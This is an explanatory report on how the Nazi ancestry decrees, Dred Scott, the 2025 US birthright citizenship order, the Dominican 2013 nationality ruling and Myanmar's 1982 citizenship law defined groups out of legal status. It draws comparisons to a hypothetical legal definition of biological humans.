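On 7 April 1933, about ten weeks after Hitler took office, a new law removed officials of "non-Aryan" descent from the civil service. The law did not define the term, but the *First Ordinance to Implement the Law* (1933) did so four days later. It classed anyone with at least one non-Aryan parent or grandparent as non-Aryan, and it required officials to presume that any ancestor who had belonged to the Jewish religion was non-Aryan.

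The law exempted officials who had held their posts since before the First World War, veterans of the front, and the fathers and sons of men killed in the war. Anyone who had joined the civil service after 1 August 1914 had to document either Aryan descent or a right to one of the exemptions, according to Jewish Virtual Library's English version of the ordinance, *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans* (1933). Other professions soon adopted similar clauses.

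The rule was aimed at a small minority, but Ehrenreich concludes in *The Nazi Ancestral Proof* that the vast majority of Germans probably had to prove their ancestry at some point. They did so by swearing an oath, producing church and civil records or, where records were missing, undergoing a supposedly scientific examination. Stationers sold millions of pocket-sized "ancestral passports". Few people questioned the requirement, and Ehrenreich thinks this was partly because so many gained from it, including genealogists, archivists and the scientists who carried out the examinations.

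### A law without a definition

The Reich Citizenship Law of 15 September 1935 divided Germans into subjects and citizens, and reserved full political rights for citizens, who had to be "of German or kindred blood". A companion law of the same day banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and people of German blood. Neither law defined who was a Jew. The citizenship law authorised the interior minister and Hitler's deputy as party leader to issue the decrees needed to carry it out and supplement it (*The Reich Citizenship Law of September 15, 1935*, 1935, translation in German History in Documents and Images).

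The definition took two months, mostly because of a dispute over people with two Jewish grandparents. *„Jüdische Mischlinge“* (Meyer, 2015), a study of people of mixed descent under Nazi rule, describes the two sides. The Nazi party wanted to treat them all as Jews. Bernhard Lösener, an official in the interior ministry, argued that a "half-Jew" was also a half-German. His ministry expected protests from non-Jewish relatives, some of whom belonged to the military elite, and worried about reactions abroad. It also wanted to avoid calculating fractions of blood and to investigate no further back than the grandparents. Hitler accepted a compromise, which became the decree of 14 November 1935.

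The decree works as a procedure:

1. Count the person's Jewish grandparents.
2. If there are three or four, the person is a Jew.
3. If there are two, the person is a Jew if at least one of these conditions holds:
   - the person belonged to a Jewish religious community when the citizenship law was issued, or joined one later;
   - the person was married to a Jew at that time, or married one later;
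   - the person was born of a marriage with a Jew that took place after the ban on such marriages came into force;
   - the person was born outside marriage after 31 July 1936, and one parent was a Jew.
4. Anyone else with one or two Jewish grandparents is a *Mischling*, a derogatory word for someone of mixed descent.

Officials called a Mischling with two Jewish grandparents "first degree" and one with a single Jewish grandparent "second degree". People with two Jewish grandparents who counted as Jews under the third step later became known as *Geltungsjuden*, roughly "deemed Jews".

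Suppose a boy's father has four Jewish grandparents and his mother has none. The boy has two Jewish grandparents, and his parents have him baptised, so only the conditions about his birth matter. The ban on mixed marriages took effect in mid-September 1935.

| Parents' marriage | Boy born 1 March 1936 | Boy born 1 March 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1935 | Mischling | Mischling |
| 2 October 1935 | Jew | Jew |
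| Never married | Mischling | Jew |

Moving the wedding by a month changes the boy's category, although his ancestry is the same. The October wedding would have been illegal, and in the first column it leaves him worse off than if his parents had never married. The later cutoff date for children of unmarried parents presumably allowed for pregnancies that began before the ban.

Belonging to the Jewish religious community or being married to a Jew could make a person with two Jewish grandparents legallyJewish, but leaving the community or being widowed did not reverse this. The November decree was based on membership on 15 September, so nobody could read the definition and then leave the community in time. Meyer describes a Hamburg man who resigned after the laws appeared and was still legally a Jew. A widow with two Jewish grandparents also remained one because her late husband had been Jewish.

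Jews could no longer vote or hold public office. Jewish civil servants who had kept their jobs under the 1933 exceptions had to retire by the end of 1935, though front-line veterans received a full pension. Mischlinge kept a provisional citizenship, which the interior minister could withdraw. The decree also left in place stricter rules in other national laws and in the Nazi party's own orders, so someone with one Jewish grandparent could be a citizen and still be excluded under those rules. A law protecting humans would create a similar inconsistency if it let every agency set its own stricter standard of who is human.

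### Race on the evidence of religion

The 1935 decree counted grandparents who were "fully Jewish by race", but Ehrenreich notes that nobody could identify a racial marker for Jews. The decree therefore treated any grandparent who had belonged to the Jewish religious community as fully Jewish. This made religion conclusive evidence, where the 1933 ordinance had used it only as a presumption.

This could create Jewish ancestry where there was none. Meyer repeats an example that the historian Saul Friedländer found in a commentary by two interior ministry officials. A non-Jewish woman converts to Judaism when she marries. After her husband dies, she leaves Judaism, marries a non-Jew and has children. Her descendants from the second marriage then have a Jewish woman in their family tree, although none of their ancestors was of Jewish descent.

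For people with two Jewish grandparents, the law also considered their own religion, and the interior ministry told officials to look for outward signs of it. A name on a Jewish community's list, the word "Mosaic" in a police register or attendance at Jewish religious lessons could be enough to count someone as Jewish, even if they had never formally joined the community. Because the definition was unclear, officials still disagreed about difficult cases, and local authorities began referring them to the Gestapo, the secret police and the office most eager to persecute, for a final decision.

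A definition of biological humans could go wrong in the same way. If no laboratory test could show whether someone was human enough, officials would rely on whatever records they had, such as a clinic's list of implant patients. Officials might then treat those records as conclusive, and someone with a mistaken entry could no longer use their actual body as evidence.

### American race law as a model

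The legal historian James Q. Whitman argued in *Hitler's American Model* (2017) that the lawyers who prepared the two Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 had studied American race law closely. His central evidence is the transcript of a meeting at the justice ministry in June 1934. The participants discussed the American states that banned interracial marriage, some of which made it a crime. Roland Freisler, a radical in the ministry who later attended the Wannsee conference, pointed out that American courts applied such laws without any scientific definition of race. He thought German judges could do the same.

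Whitman also found that some Nazi lawyers considered the American rules too harsh. If applied to Jewish ancestry, Virginia's standard of "no trace whatsoever" would have classed far more people as Jews than the 1935 decree did.

Historians disagree about how much American law influenced Nazi policy. A few years before Whitman, Jens-Uwe Guettel had argued that American segregation law had very little influence. Germany had its own precedents, since its colonial governors had banned mixed marriages in Africa before the First World War. Nazi antisemitism also did not depend on an American source. Whitman does not claim that the Germans simply copied American statutes. The transcript is good evidence that they were interested in American law and found it encouraging, but much weaker evidence that the Nuremberg Laws would have looked different without it. The decree's method of counting grandparents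 was already in the German ordinance of 1933.

### How many people the definition covered

The government did not know how many people it was classifying when it adopted the decree. According to Meyer, official estimates of the number of Mischlinge averaged about 750,000. The census of 17 May 1939, which asked about each person's four grandparents, found fewer than a sixth as many.

Published figures from this census differ, mainly because they cover different territory. A provisional official table, printed with *Die Ausländer im Deutschen Reich 1939*, lists 330,892 Jews, 72,738 first-degree Mischlinge and 42,811 second-degree Mischlinge. It includes Austria and the Sudetenland, the border region Germany had taken from Czechoslovakia, but leaves out Memel, Danzig and the land Germany later took from Poland and Belgium. Meyer also gives slightly lower figures, presumably from the final count: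 330,539, 71,126 and 41,456. The encyclopaedia article *1939 German census* gives much lower numbers of Mischlinge for Germany within its borders of January 1938, before it annexed Austria and the Sudetenland.

| Territory | First degree | Second degree |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, borders of January 1938 | 52,005 | 32,669 |
| Austria | 16,938 | 7,391 |
| Sudetenland (provisional) | 2,186 | 1,301 |
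| Sum of the three | 71,129 | 41,361 |
| Lower national figures | 71,126 | 41,456 |

The sums are within a hundred of the lower national figures, so territory explains nearly all of the difference.

The census also defined Jews more narrowly than the decree, counting only people with three or four Jewish grandparents. It placed the deemed Jews, whom the decree treated as Jews, among the first-degree Mischlinge, and without them about 64,000 people remain in that category. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Jewish share of the population, 0.42%, included people with one or two Jewish grandparents, but the official table shows that it did not.

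People gave details of their grandparents on a card in a sealed envelope that only the statistical office was supposed to open. From April 1941 the office passed the cards to local registration authorities. Historians still dispute whether the police used them to prepare deportations.

### Hitler's exemptions

The decree allowed Hitler to exempt anyone from its rules, by reclassifying a Jew as a Mischling or a Mischling as "German-blooded". Meyer cites the historian Jeremy Noakes, who counted 9,636 petitions between 1935 and May 1941, of which 263 succeeded. That is less than 3%, but the number of exemptions is uncertain. Lösener applied the figure of 263 only to deemed Jews who had become first-degree Mischlinge, and other estimates range from about 1,300 exemptions in all to 3,000 for deemed Jews alone. The figure of 3,000 comes from Wilhelm Stuckart, the state secretary at the interior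 ministry, who probably exaggerated it to support an argument.

Applicants usually wrote about their war service, their loyalty or their distance from Judaism. Hamburg's officials instead considered whether the public had a strong interest in granting the request, and they nearly always recommended refusal. One of the few requests they supported came from a police officer on behalf of his daughter, whom the health office had described as a "prototype of the Nordic girl".

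An exemption was never quite as secure as ordinary status. Successful applicants' ancestry certificates were printed on blue paper, unlike everyone else's. The government stopped processing petitions in 1942, and the party office that supervised these cases regarded exemptions as provisional and hoped to withdraw them. Even so, Meyer concludes that the delay they provided saved a considerable number of lives. People whom a hostile majority had excluded from a protected class might also gain from a power to grant exemptions, but a constitution that relied on it would leave them dependent on a ruler's favour.

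### Replacing a father in court

Someone with a Jewish father could also try to prove that he was not their biological father. The Nazis had let public prosecutors challenge a child's paternity at any time to establish everyone's true descent, and the people they were persecuting used this rule to protect themselves. A mother would testify to a secret affair with a non-Jewish man, and the court would then decide who the father was.

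Meyer examined 66 such Hamburg cases decided between 1938 and 1944. In 54, or 82%, the person's status improved, usually from first-degree Mischling to German-blooded. The courts decided 24 cases on testimony and documents alone. In the other 42 they called experts, who compared blood groups and the shapes of noses and ears, often from photographs if the supposed father was dead. The categories of Nazi racial science were flexible enough to support almost any conclusion.

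The success rate does not show what would have happened if everyone had tried this. Prosecutors chose which cases to bring, and a claim needed a mother or other witnesses willing to lie. Claims were also easier for people born outside marriage who hardly knew their legal father.

Cases became more frequent after deportations from Germany began in the autumn of 1941. Courts then tried to find deported men so that experts could examine them, as the procedure required. The Gestapo refused to produce them, and the justice minister told judges to treat any deported Jew as unavailable.

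### Calmeyer's decisions in the Netherlands

In the occupied Netherlands, where Jews had to register with the authorities, the German lawyer Hans Calmeyer ruled on doubtful cases from March 1941. Satink (2018), in *Hans Calmeyer (1903-1972)*, explains that Calmeyer persuaded Berlin to let people contest their registration, which German rules did not provide for. Petitioners had to prove their case, but he accepted many more kinds of evidence than the genealogical office in Germany did. While a petition was pending, the petitioner was on a list that normally prevented deportation.

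Forgery became common. People wrote love letters on paper fifty or sixty years old to document affairs that had never happened, and the Red Cross supplied blank cards for invented blood transfusions. Two of the lawyers involved later said that 95% of about 2,000 favourable decisions had involved deception, and that Calmeyer knew it.

*Hans Georg Calmeyer (1903–1972)*, an account of his career by the Dutch museum Nationaal Onderduikmuseum, reports that he decided 3,709 of 5,667 petitions favourably, about 65%. Estimates of how many people he saved range from at most 50 to 18,000. Calmeyer himself gave the higher figure while he was a prisoner of the Allies. The best-supported number may be van den Boomgaard's. She was the first to use all the personal files, and she found in *Voor de nazi's geen Jood* that more than 2,500 Jews escaped deportation by evading the racial rules.

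Calmeyer's reputation is still disputed, because he also refused nearly 2,000 people, many of whom the Germans then deported. He never gave reasons for a refusal, so lawyers could not learn what would persuade him. One defender, Ruth van Galen-Herrmann, whose own name was on one of his lists, argues that publishing his standards would have revealed to his superiors how he was letting himself be deceived. Unexplained decisions in an ordinary court protect the official at the applicant's expense, but Calmeyer's secrecy may have protected applicants too, because the law itself threatened them.

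Calmeyer could not protect everyone whose case he favoured. An Amstelveen doctor, Arie de Froe, used body measurements to argue that Jews of Portuguese origin were not racially Jewish, and Calmeyer agreed to a separate list of 400 of them. The police arrested many of them anyway. A German official then inspected the group, called them racially inferior and had them deported.

### Pressure to widen the persecuted class

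Party officials never accepted the compromise of 1935. While they tried to change it, other rules pushed first-degree Mischlinge towards the Jewish category. First-degree Mischlinge needed permission to marry someone of German blood, and those who married a Jew became Jews in law. Of 94 surviving applications for permission from Hamburg between 1935 and 1938, 88 failed at the city's health office. Examiners could object that a non-Jewish partner who looked "Nordic" was too valuable to lose, or that the state had no interest in one who did not look "Nordic" having children.

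In 1941 Walter Gross, who ran the party's office for racial policy, used existing discrimination against Mischlinge to justify more of it. He argued that they already received much the same treatment as Jews in practice, so the law should treat the two groups alike too.

Senior officials discussed the status of people of mixed descent at the Wannsee conference in Berlin on 20 January 1942, where they coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The minutes, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Wannsee Protocol* (1942), refer to deportation and murder as "evacuation" and "final solution". Reinhard Heydrich, head of the security police, proposed treating first-degree Mischlinge as Jews, except those who had children with a spouse of German blood and those who already held an official exemption. Each exemption would be open to review. Those exempted would have to accept sterilisation,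 which the minutes call voluntary, to stay in Germany.

Second-degree Mischlinge would generally count as Germans, but Heydrich wanted to treat some as Jews, including those whose appearance was "racially particularly objectionable" and those whose police and political record supposedly showed that they felt and behaved like Jews. These tests would have added looks and conduct to a definition based on grandparents and made it much easier to classify people at will.

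Stuckart objected that the plan would mean endless administrative work. He proposed compulsory sterilisation and a law dissolving mixed marriages instead. Nobody at the conference objected to murdering the people already classified as Jews.

Officials met again in March and October 1942. In October they agreed that first-degree Mischlinge could remain in Germany if they were sterilised and that all second-degree Mischlinge should count as Germans. Neither the general sterilisation nor the forced divorces happened. The government did not extend the definition of a Jew within Germany, and most Mischlinge there survived.

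Historians explain this in different ways. Uwe Dietrich Adam thought that officials waited for instructions that Hitler never gave. Noakes credits them with actively defending the line between the categories, but notes that this made it easier to murder those on the other side. John Grenville thought that Hitler was only waiting for the right moment. Another explanation is that Germany lacked the doctors to sterilise so many people during the war, but Meyer finds this unconvincing because other sterilisations and the killing of psychiatric patients continued.

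Life still became much harder for Mischlinge in Germany. In 1942 the government excluded those of the first degree from secondary schools and stopped considering their applications to marry. The army dismissed more of them, and the state later conscripted many for forced labour.

The same compromise protected almost nobody in the occupied territories of eastern Europe, where officials adopted a wider definition of a Jew and generally treated people of mixed descent as Jews. Lösener had argued that classing them as Jews would hand valuable German blood to the enemy, but his opponents replied that these people had none. Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS, eventually stopped discussion of the definition because he did not want rules to limit what he could do in the East.

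## Mass loss of citizenship by reclassification: the United States, the Dominican Republic and Myanmar

The German decree of 1935 took rights from people who had undoubtedly been citizens. Elsewhere, courts and officials have had a similar effect by deciding that a group never had citizenship. The US Supreme Court did this to Black Americans in 1857, and the Dominican Constitutional Court did it to people of Haitian descent in 2013. Myanmar's governments have for decades taken the same position on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. This argument is a serious problem for a non-loss rule, because people deemed never to have had a status cannot invoke a rule against losing it.

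### Dred Scott's claim to citizenship

In 1834 John Emerson, an army surgeon, took Dred Scott, whom he held as a slave, from Missouri to Illinois, a free state. Two years later Emerson moved him to Fort Snelling, in what is now Minnesota, where federal law banned slavery. Scott married there, and in 1838 Emerson took the family back to Missouri. Scott eventually sued for freedom, arguing that living on free soil had ended his slavery. A jury in St Louis agreed, but Missouri's highest court reversed the verdict.

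Scott then sued in a federal court, which could hear the case only if he and John Sandford of New York, who now claimed to own him, were citizens of different states. Sandford replied that Scott was not a citizen of Missouri, because his ancestors were "of pure African blood" and had come to the country as slaves. Scott's lawyers accepted those facts but argued that they did not prevent him from being a citizen.

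The Constitution mentioned citizens without defining them. Under English common law, anyone born in the king's territory was his subject, and American lawyers had generally applied the same rule to free people's citizenship. But southern states increasingly refused to apply it to Black people, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's birthright citizenship ruling in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026). A Georgia court held in 1853 that even emancipation could not make a Black person a citizen.

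### Taney's closed list

The Supreme Court ruled against Scott in March 1857 by seven votes to two. The main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, by Chief Justice Roger Taney, argues as follows:

1. "Citizens" and "the people of the United States" are two names for the same body, which made the Constitution and holds power under it.
2. The original members were those whom the states recognised as citizens when the Constitution took effect. It was made for them and their descendants.
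3. No state can add anyone to this body. A state may treat a freed man as its own citizen, but he does not thereby become a citizen of the United States.
4. When the Constitution took effect, no state regarded Africans brought over as slaves, or their descendants, as part of the people, even if they were free.
5. Their descendants therefore cannot be citizens, however long they have been free.

Taney held that Congress could naturalise only people born abroad, so it would take a constitutional amendment to make Black Americans citizens.

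Taney's evidence for the fourth step came from colonial laws. A Maryland law of 1717 enslaved for life any free Black person who married a white person, except the children of white women. A Massachusetts law of 1705 punished Black people with whipping if they struck a white person. Taney concluded that white people at the time had thought Black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He presented this as history rather than his own opinion. He wrote that the court's duty was to apply the Constitution as its framers had meant it, and that judges had no role in deciding whether the old laws were just.

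This rule is a descent test with an exception for naturalised foreigners. Because nobody had recorded who belonged to "the people" in 1788, a court could decide 69 years later that a whole group had not belonged. A descent test for biological humans would carry the same risk if a later court could decide who had counted as human on the starting date.

The 1860 census counted about 488,000 free Black people and nearly four million enslaved people. The ruling immediately denied the free people's claim to citizenship, and it would also exclude enslaved people if they ever became free. (A little over half of the free Black people lived in slave states. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 opinion mistakenly gives roughly the national total, almost 500,000, as the number in the South alone.) Ancestry was enough to exclude them, without any proof about their own birth or conduct.

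### Curtis's reply

Taney had claimed that no state regarded Black people as citizens. Justice Benjamin Curtis, dissenting, pointed to five that did. In New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina, free native-born people were citizens even if they descended from slaves, and the men among them could vote on the same terms as white men.

Curtis relied on state constitutions and court decisions. The New Hampshire constitution, for instance, gave the vote to every inhabitant with the necessary qualifications, which did not include colour. North Carolina's Supreme Court had held that slaves freed in the state became citizens if they had been born there. It added that free Black men had commonly voted until the state amended its constitution to stop them.

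Curtis also found that the founders had considered a racial limit and rejected it. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, promised the privileges of citizens to the "free inhabitants" of each state, except paupers, vagabonds and fugitives. In June 1778 the delegates from South Carolina moved to insert the word "white". Two states voted for the change, eight voted against it, and one was divided.

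The Constitution was made in the name of "the people". If Black men could vote in five states when those states ratified it, they were among the people who made it. Curtis thought it would be strange if the Constitution then took away their citizenship.

Curtis's history was much better than Taney's, but his rule would have protected only some Black Americans. He worried that if Congress could choose which native-born people were citizens, it could reserve political power for an oligarchy, because nothing in the Constitution limited that choice. He therefore left the choice to each state. A free person born in a state that refused to recognise Black citizens would still have had no national citizenship. The other dissenter, John McLean, thought birth in the country was enough for citizenship.

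Scott gained his freedom anyway, because a new owner released the family in May 1857. He died the following year.

### A definition by birth

The government began to abandon the ruling during the Civil War. In 1862 Edward Bates, Lincoln's attorney general, advised that everyone born in the country was presumptively a citizen, whatever their colour. In 1866 Congress wrote much the same rule into a civil rights act, but opponents objected that a statute could not overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, settled the matter by making citizens of all persons born or naturalised in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof".

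The Fourteenth Amendment reversed Taney's ruling in Dred Scott by making ancestry irrelevant to citizenship. Courts now had to determine only where a person was born and whether one of a few exceptions applied, rather than how people in 1788 had regarded that person's ancestors. Senator Jacob Howard, the clause's main author, wanted to put citizenship beyond the power of legislatures.

The first draft of the 1866 act was much narrower. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurring opinion in the 2026 case, Senator Lyman Trumbull first proposed to make citizens of "all persons of African descent born in the United States". He soon replaced this with wording that covered all persons born in the country and not subject to a foreign power. Senator Edgar Cowan, who opposed the bill, complained that the children of Chinese and Roma immigrants would become citizens too, and the bill's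 supporters agreed that they would. Under the original wording, a later court could have asked how much African descent a person needed, and the children of immigrants would have had no protection.

The words "subject to the jurisdiction thereof" in the new definition still excluded the children of foreign diplomats, who are immune from American law, and people born into Native American tribes, which the United States treated as separate nations. In 1924, Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the country.

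Officials and legal scholars soon tried to enlarge the exception. In the 1880s, during a campaign against Chinese immigration, the State Department began refusing to recognise some US-born children of foreign parents as citizens. Several legal scholars argued that the amendment covered only children whose parents had a permanent home in the country. The government used this theory against Wong Kim Ark, who was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1898.

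### The birthright citizenship order

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revived the argument in Executive Order 14160. The order denied citizenship to a child born in the United States if neither of these conditions held:

- the mother was a citizen or was in the country lawfully and permanently;
- the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident.

The Migration Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, and Pennsylvania State University estimated that the order would exclude about 255,000 newborns a year from citizenship. It applied only to children born at least 30 days after it was issued, so no one already alive would have lost citizenship, as with Canada's second-generation cut-off. A birth certificate would no longer have proved citizenship by itself, even for the child of two citizens, because it does not usually record the parents' immigration status.

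States, nonprofit groups and expectant parents sued immediately, and several federal courts blocked the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara*. The case that reached the Supreme Court began in New Hampshire, where a judge provisionally let the plaintiffs represent every affected child in the country.

The government agreed that citizenship at birth depended on allegiance, and it did not defend *Dred Scott*. But it argued that a child owed enough allegiance only if the parents had made the United States their permanent home. There was some evidence for this. A congressman suggested in 1866 that the children of "temporary sojourners" might not be citizens, and the 1898 opinion repeatedly mentioned that Wong's parents were permanent residents.

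On 30 June 2026 the court ruled the order unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that being "subject to the jurisdiction" of a country means being subject to its power to govern, and the United States can arrest and try a tourist as well as a resident. English law had applied the rule even to a child whose mother left the day after the birth. The congressional debates hardly mentioned permanent homes, which courts had long found difficult to identify. The clause also contains none of the order's key words, such as "mother", "father", "lawful" and "temporary".

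Six justices ruled against the order, but only five accepted this reading of the constitutional definition, which had stood for 158 years. Brett Kavanaugh thought the order broke a 1940 federal statute that uses the same words as the amendment, and that Congress was free to change the statute. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented. If one of those five had agreed with Kavanaugh instead, the order would still have failed, but an ordinary act of Congress could have brought it back.

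### A worker "in transit" for decades

From 1929, the Dominican Republic's constitution also gave citizenship to everyone born in the country, with a seemingly minor exception for the children of foreign diplomats and of people "in transit". A 1939 regulation gave foreigners ten days to pass through the country on their way to another destination.

For most of the twentieth century, Dominican sugar companies and governments recruited Haitians to cut cane. Many stayed in settlements beside the plantations and had children. The parents' only document was often a company work card, which many registrars accepted. The children received Dominican birth certificates and, as adults, identity cards and the vote.

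The authorities narrowed the rule in stages. A 2004 migration law classed all non-residents as people in transit, including temporary workers and people without valid papers. In 2005 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of two girls whom officials had refused to register. It held that parents do not pass their migration status to their children, and that a person who has developed ties in a country is not in transit there. The Dominican Supreme Court upheld the migration law three months later. In 2007 the Central Electoral Board, which runs the civil registry, told its officials to stop issuing copies of suspect birth certificates. A new constitution in 2010 expressly excluded the children of foreigners living in the country illegally.

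These changes left the citizenship of many adults in doubt, because they had been born under the old constitution. One was Juliana Deguis Pierre, born in 1984 to Haitian parents. In 2008 she took her birth certificate to a registry office to apply for an identity card, and the officials kept the certificate.

The Constitutional Court decided her case in judgment TC/0168/13 on 23 September 2013. It reasoned that the ten-day limit had applied only to travellers passing through, who were just one category of foreigners in transit. It held that the constitutional exception had always covered every foreigner without permanent legal residence, including cane cutters on temporary contracts. Under this reading, a labourer could live in the country for thirty years and still count as in transit. Since Deguis had not shown that either parent was a legal resident when she was born, the court concluded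 that she had never been Dominican.

The court also ordered the electoral board to search every birth register since June 1929 for other people in her position and move them to a separate list. Someone could lose their nationality because their grandparents had lacked a permit eighty years earlier.

Two provisions of the 2010 constitution should have prevented this. One bars retroactive laws, except where they help a defendant or prisoner. The other recognises as Dominican everyone who had the nationality when the constitution took effect, which is in effect a non-loss rule. The court avoided both by treating its decision as an explanation of what the old wording had always meant. On that view, the law did not change in 2013, and the people concerned had no Dominican nationality to preserve.

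Two of the thirteen judges dissented. Defenders of the ruling argued that every state may decide who its nationals are, and that nobody would be stateless because Haiti gives its nationality to the children of Haitians. That was true of some of those affected, but many had no Haitian papers and had never been to Haiti. Families who had lived in the Dominican Republic for several generations could find it hard to prove that they qualified.

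### How many people the Dominican ruling affected

Nobody knew how many people the court had reclassified, and the estimates covered different groups. The electoral board searched its registers soon after the judgment and reported about 24,000 people whose foreign parents had lacked the right papers, of whom nearly 14,000 were of Haitian descent. This count left out people whose births had never been registered.

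A 2012 national survey, taken before the judgment, found about 210,000 people born in the country to Haitian immigrants. Human rights groups and the United Nations adopted this figure, but it included people with one Dominican parent, who were entitled to nationality through that parent. The UN refugee agency later lowered its estimate to about 134,000 by counting only people whose parents were both born abroad. This estimate left out immigrants' grandchildren, whom the judgment could also affect. The best estimate is well above 100,000, but nobody has counted them properly.

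### Two groups under Law 169-14

After strong criticism abroad, the Dominican Congress unanimously passed Law 169-14 in May 2014. It divided those born before 18 April 2007 in two:

- Group A consisted of people whose births were in the civil registry. The law validated the entries and recognised these people as Dominicans.
- Group B consisted of people with no entry. They could register as foreigners, obtain a migration permit and apply for naturalisation two years later.

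The law made nationality depend on a registrar's past decision, so two brothers who grew up in the same village could differ in nationality. If a registrar had accepted their father's work card in 1985 but a stricter colleague had refused it in 1988, the elder brother was a Dominican and the younger one a foreigner.

Group B did especially badly. Its members had until 1 February 2015 to register, and only 8,755 applied. The president approved the naturalisation of about 750 of them in 2020, but rights groups reported years later that hardly any had received Dominican papers. Those who missed the deadline have no clear route to nationality.

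Even Group A recovered slowly. The electoral board eventually identified about 61,000 members. By the early 2020s, roughly 27,000 of them (44%) had collected a valid birth certificate or identity card. Some did not know they were on the list, and officials still refused to serve others. The board also copied many people's records into separate books, which made it easy to single them out again. Deguis received her own identity card in 2014.

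The Inter-American Court ruled on the subject again in August 2014, in a case about families whom Dominican officials had expelled to Haiti. It held that the 2013 judgment and parts of the new law violated the rights to nationality and equality, and ordered the country to end their legal effect. In November the Dominican Constitutional Court ruled that the country had never validly accepted the Inter-American Court's authority, because Congress had not approved the acceptance signed in 1999. The Dominican court had similarly ruled in 2013 that Deguis had never validly acquired citizenship.

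The 2013 judgment remains in place, and Law 169-14 is still the main remedy. The Dominican Republic has greatly increased deportations to Haiti, to more than 270,000 in 2024. Rights groups report that immigration officers often rely on appearance and sometimes expel people born in the Dominican Republic. Being without an identity card has become much more dangerous for these people.

### Myanmar's three classes of citizenship

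Myanmar's legislature, unlike the Dominican one, excluded the Rohingya through a general law that does not name them. The country, then called Burma, became independent from Britain in January 1948. Its first citizenship law recognised members of the indigenous groups, but it also recognised people of any ethnicity if they and their parents had been born in the country and their ancestors had lived there permanently for at least two generations. Most Rohingya families could meet that test, and governments of the 1950s gave many of them the same registration cards as everyone else.

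In October 1982 the military-backed government of Ne Win replaced this law. The new one has three classes:

- Full citizens are mainly members of eight named peoples, such as the Burmans and the Rakhine, and of other ethnic groups that settled in the country before 1823.
- Associate citizens are people who had already applied for citizenship under the 1948 law and were waiting for a decision.
- Naturalised citizens are people who can give "conclusive evidence" that they or their parents lived in the country before independence. Adults must also speak one of the national languages well.

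The year 1823 was the last before Britain's first war with Burma, which led to the annexation of Arakan, now Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived. The 1948 law already used this date, but the date did far more harm after 1982, when families settled for two generations no longer had their own route to citizenship.

The date also burdened some people far more than others. The law presumed that Burmans as a group qualified, so they did not have to show where their ancestors lived in 1823. Rohingya farmers had no such presumption to rely on, and few farming families anywhere could document where their ancestors had lived 159 years earlier.

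Some evidence for the Rohingya as a group dates from 1799, when a Scottish doctor, Francis Buchanan, recorded that Muslims long settled in Arakan called themselves "Rooinga". Myanmar's governments say that most Muslims in the area descend from labourers who came from Bengal under British rule, and many historians agree that this migration was large. Some also think the name became a common political identity only in the 1950s. This history should not have decided anyone's citizenship in 1982, because most of the people concerned, and their parents, had been born in the country.

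No independent judge ever heard the dispute. The law lets the Council of State, which was then the country's highest executive body, decide whether an ethnic group is national, and officials who apply the law need not give reasons. In 1990 a state newspaper printed a list of 135 recognised groups, which included the Kaman, a smaller Muslim people in Rakhine, but not the Rohingya. Later governments have treated this list as final, although it is not in the 1982 law.

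### How the Rohingya lost their papers

On paper, the 1982 law also had a non-loss rule, under which anyone who was already a citizen when it came into force remained one unless they had obtained citizenship by fraud. Many Rohingya should have kept full citizenship under this rule, whether or not the government accepted that the Rohingya had settled in the country before 1823. They lost it when the authorities replaced their identity cards.

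1. From 1989 officials collected the old registration cards and issued new ones in three colours: pink for full citizens, blue for associate citizens and green for naturalised citizens. Many Rohingya handed in their old cards and received nothing in return.
2. From 1995 the government gave many of them white cards, which were temporary and did not count as evidence of citizenship. Holders could still vote, and did so in the 2010 election.
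3. In February 2015, after Buddhist nationalists protested against letting white-card holders vote in a planned referendum, President Thein Sein announced that the cards would expire on 31 March. This excluded most Rohingya from that year's election.
4. The government then offered another card, whose holders could apply to have their citizenship verified. Many Rohingya refused it because it treated them as foreigners who had yet to prove their case, and officials often recorded them as "Bengali".

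None of these steps formally revoked anyone's citizenship. But each new card was weaker proof of status than the one before, and people who had surrendered the oldest card could no longer prove the status they had once held. Enumerators in Myanmar's 2014 census also refused to count people who called themselves Rohingya, and officials estimated that the census missed about 1.09 million people in Rakhine.

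Without citizenship, Rohingya people needed permission to travel between townships and, in some areas, to marry. In August 2017 the army responded to attacks by Rohingya insurgents with a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Critical Hearings in Rohingya Genocide Case* (2026).

About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees now live in Bangladesh. Roughly 600,000 Rohingya remain in Myanmar, including more than 100,000 in camps set up after violence in 2012. Over 100,000 more are in Malaysia. Nearly all of these roughly 1.9 million people are stateless.

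### The genocide judgment of November 2026

The Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in November 2019. The International Court of Justice in The Hague soon issued unanimous interim orders to protect the Rohingya, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The full hearings followed in January 2026. IIMM's *ICJ*, a timeline by United Nations investigators, lists three witnesses and an expert called by The Gambia and one witness called by Myanmar.

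On 19 November 2026 the court ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state guilty of genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judges rejected the defence that the 2017 campaign was a lawful operation against insurgents, and cited evidence that soldiers and police had killed about 10,000 Rohingya. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the crimes.

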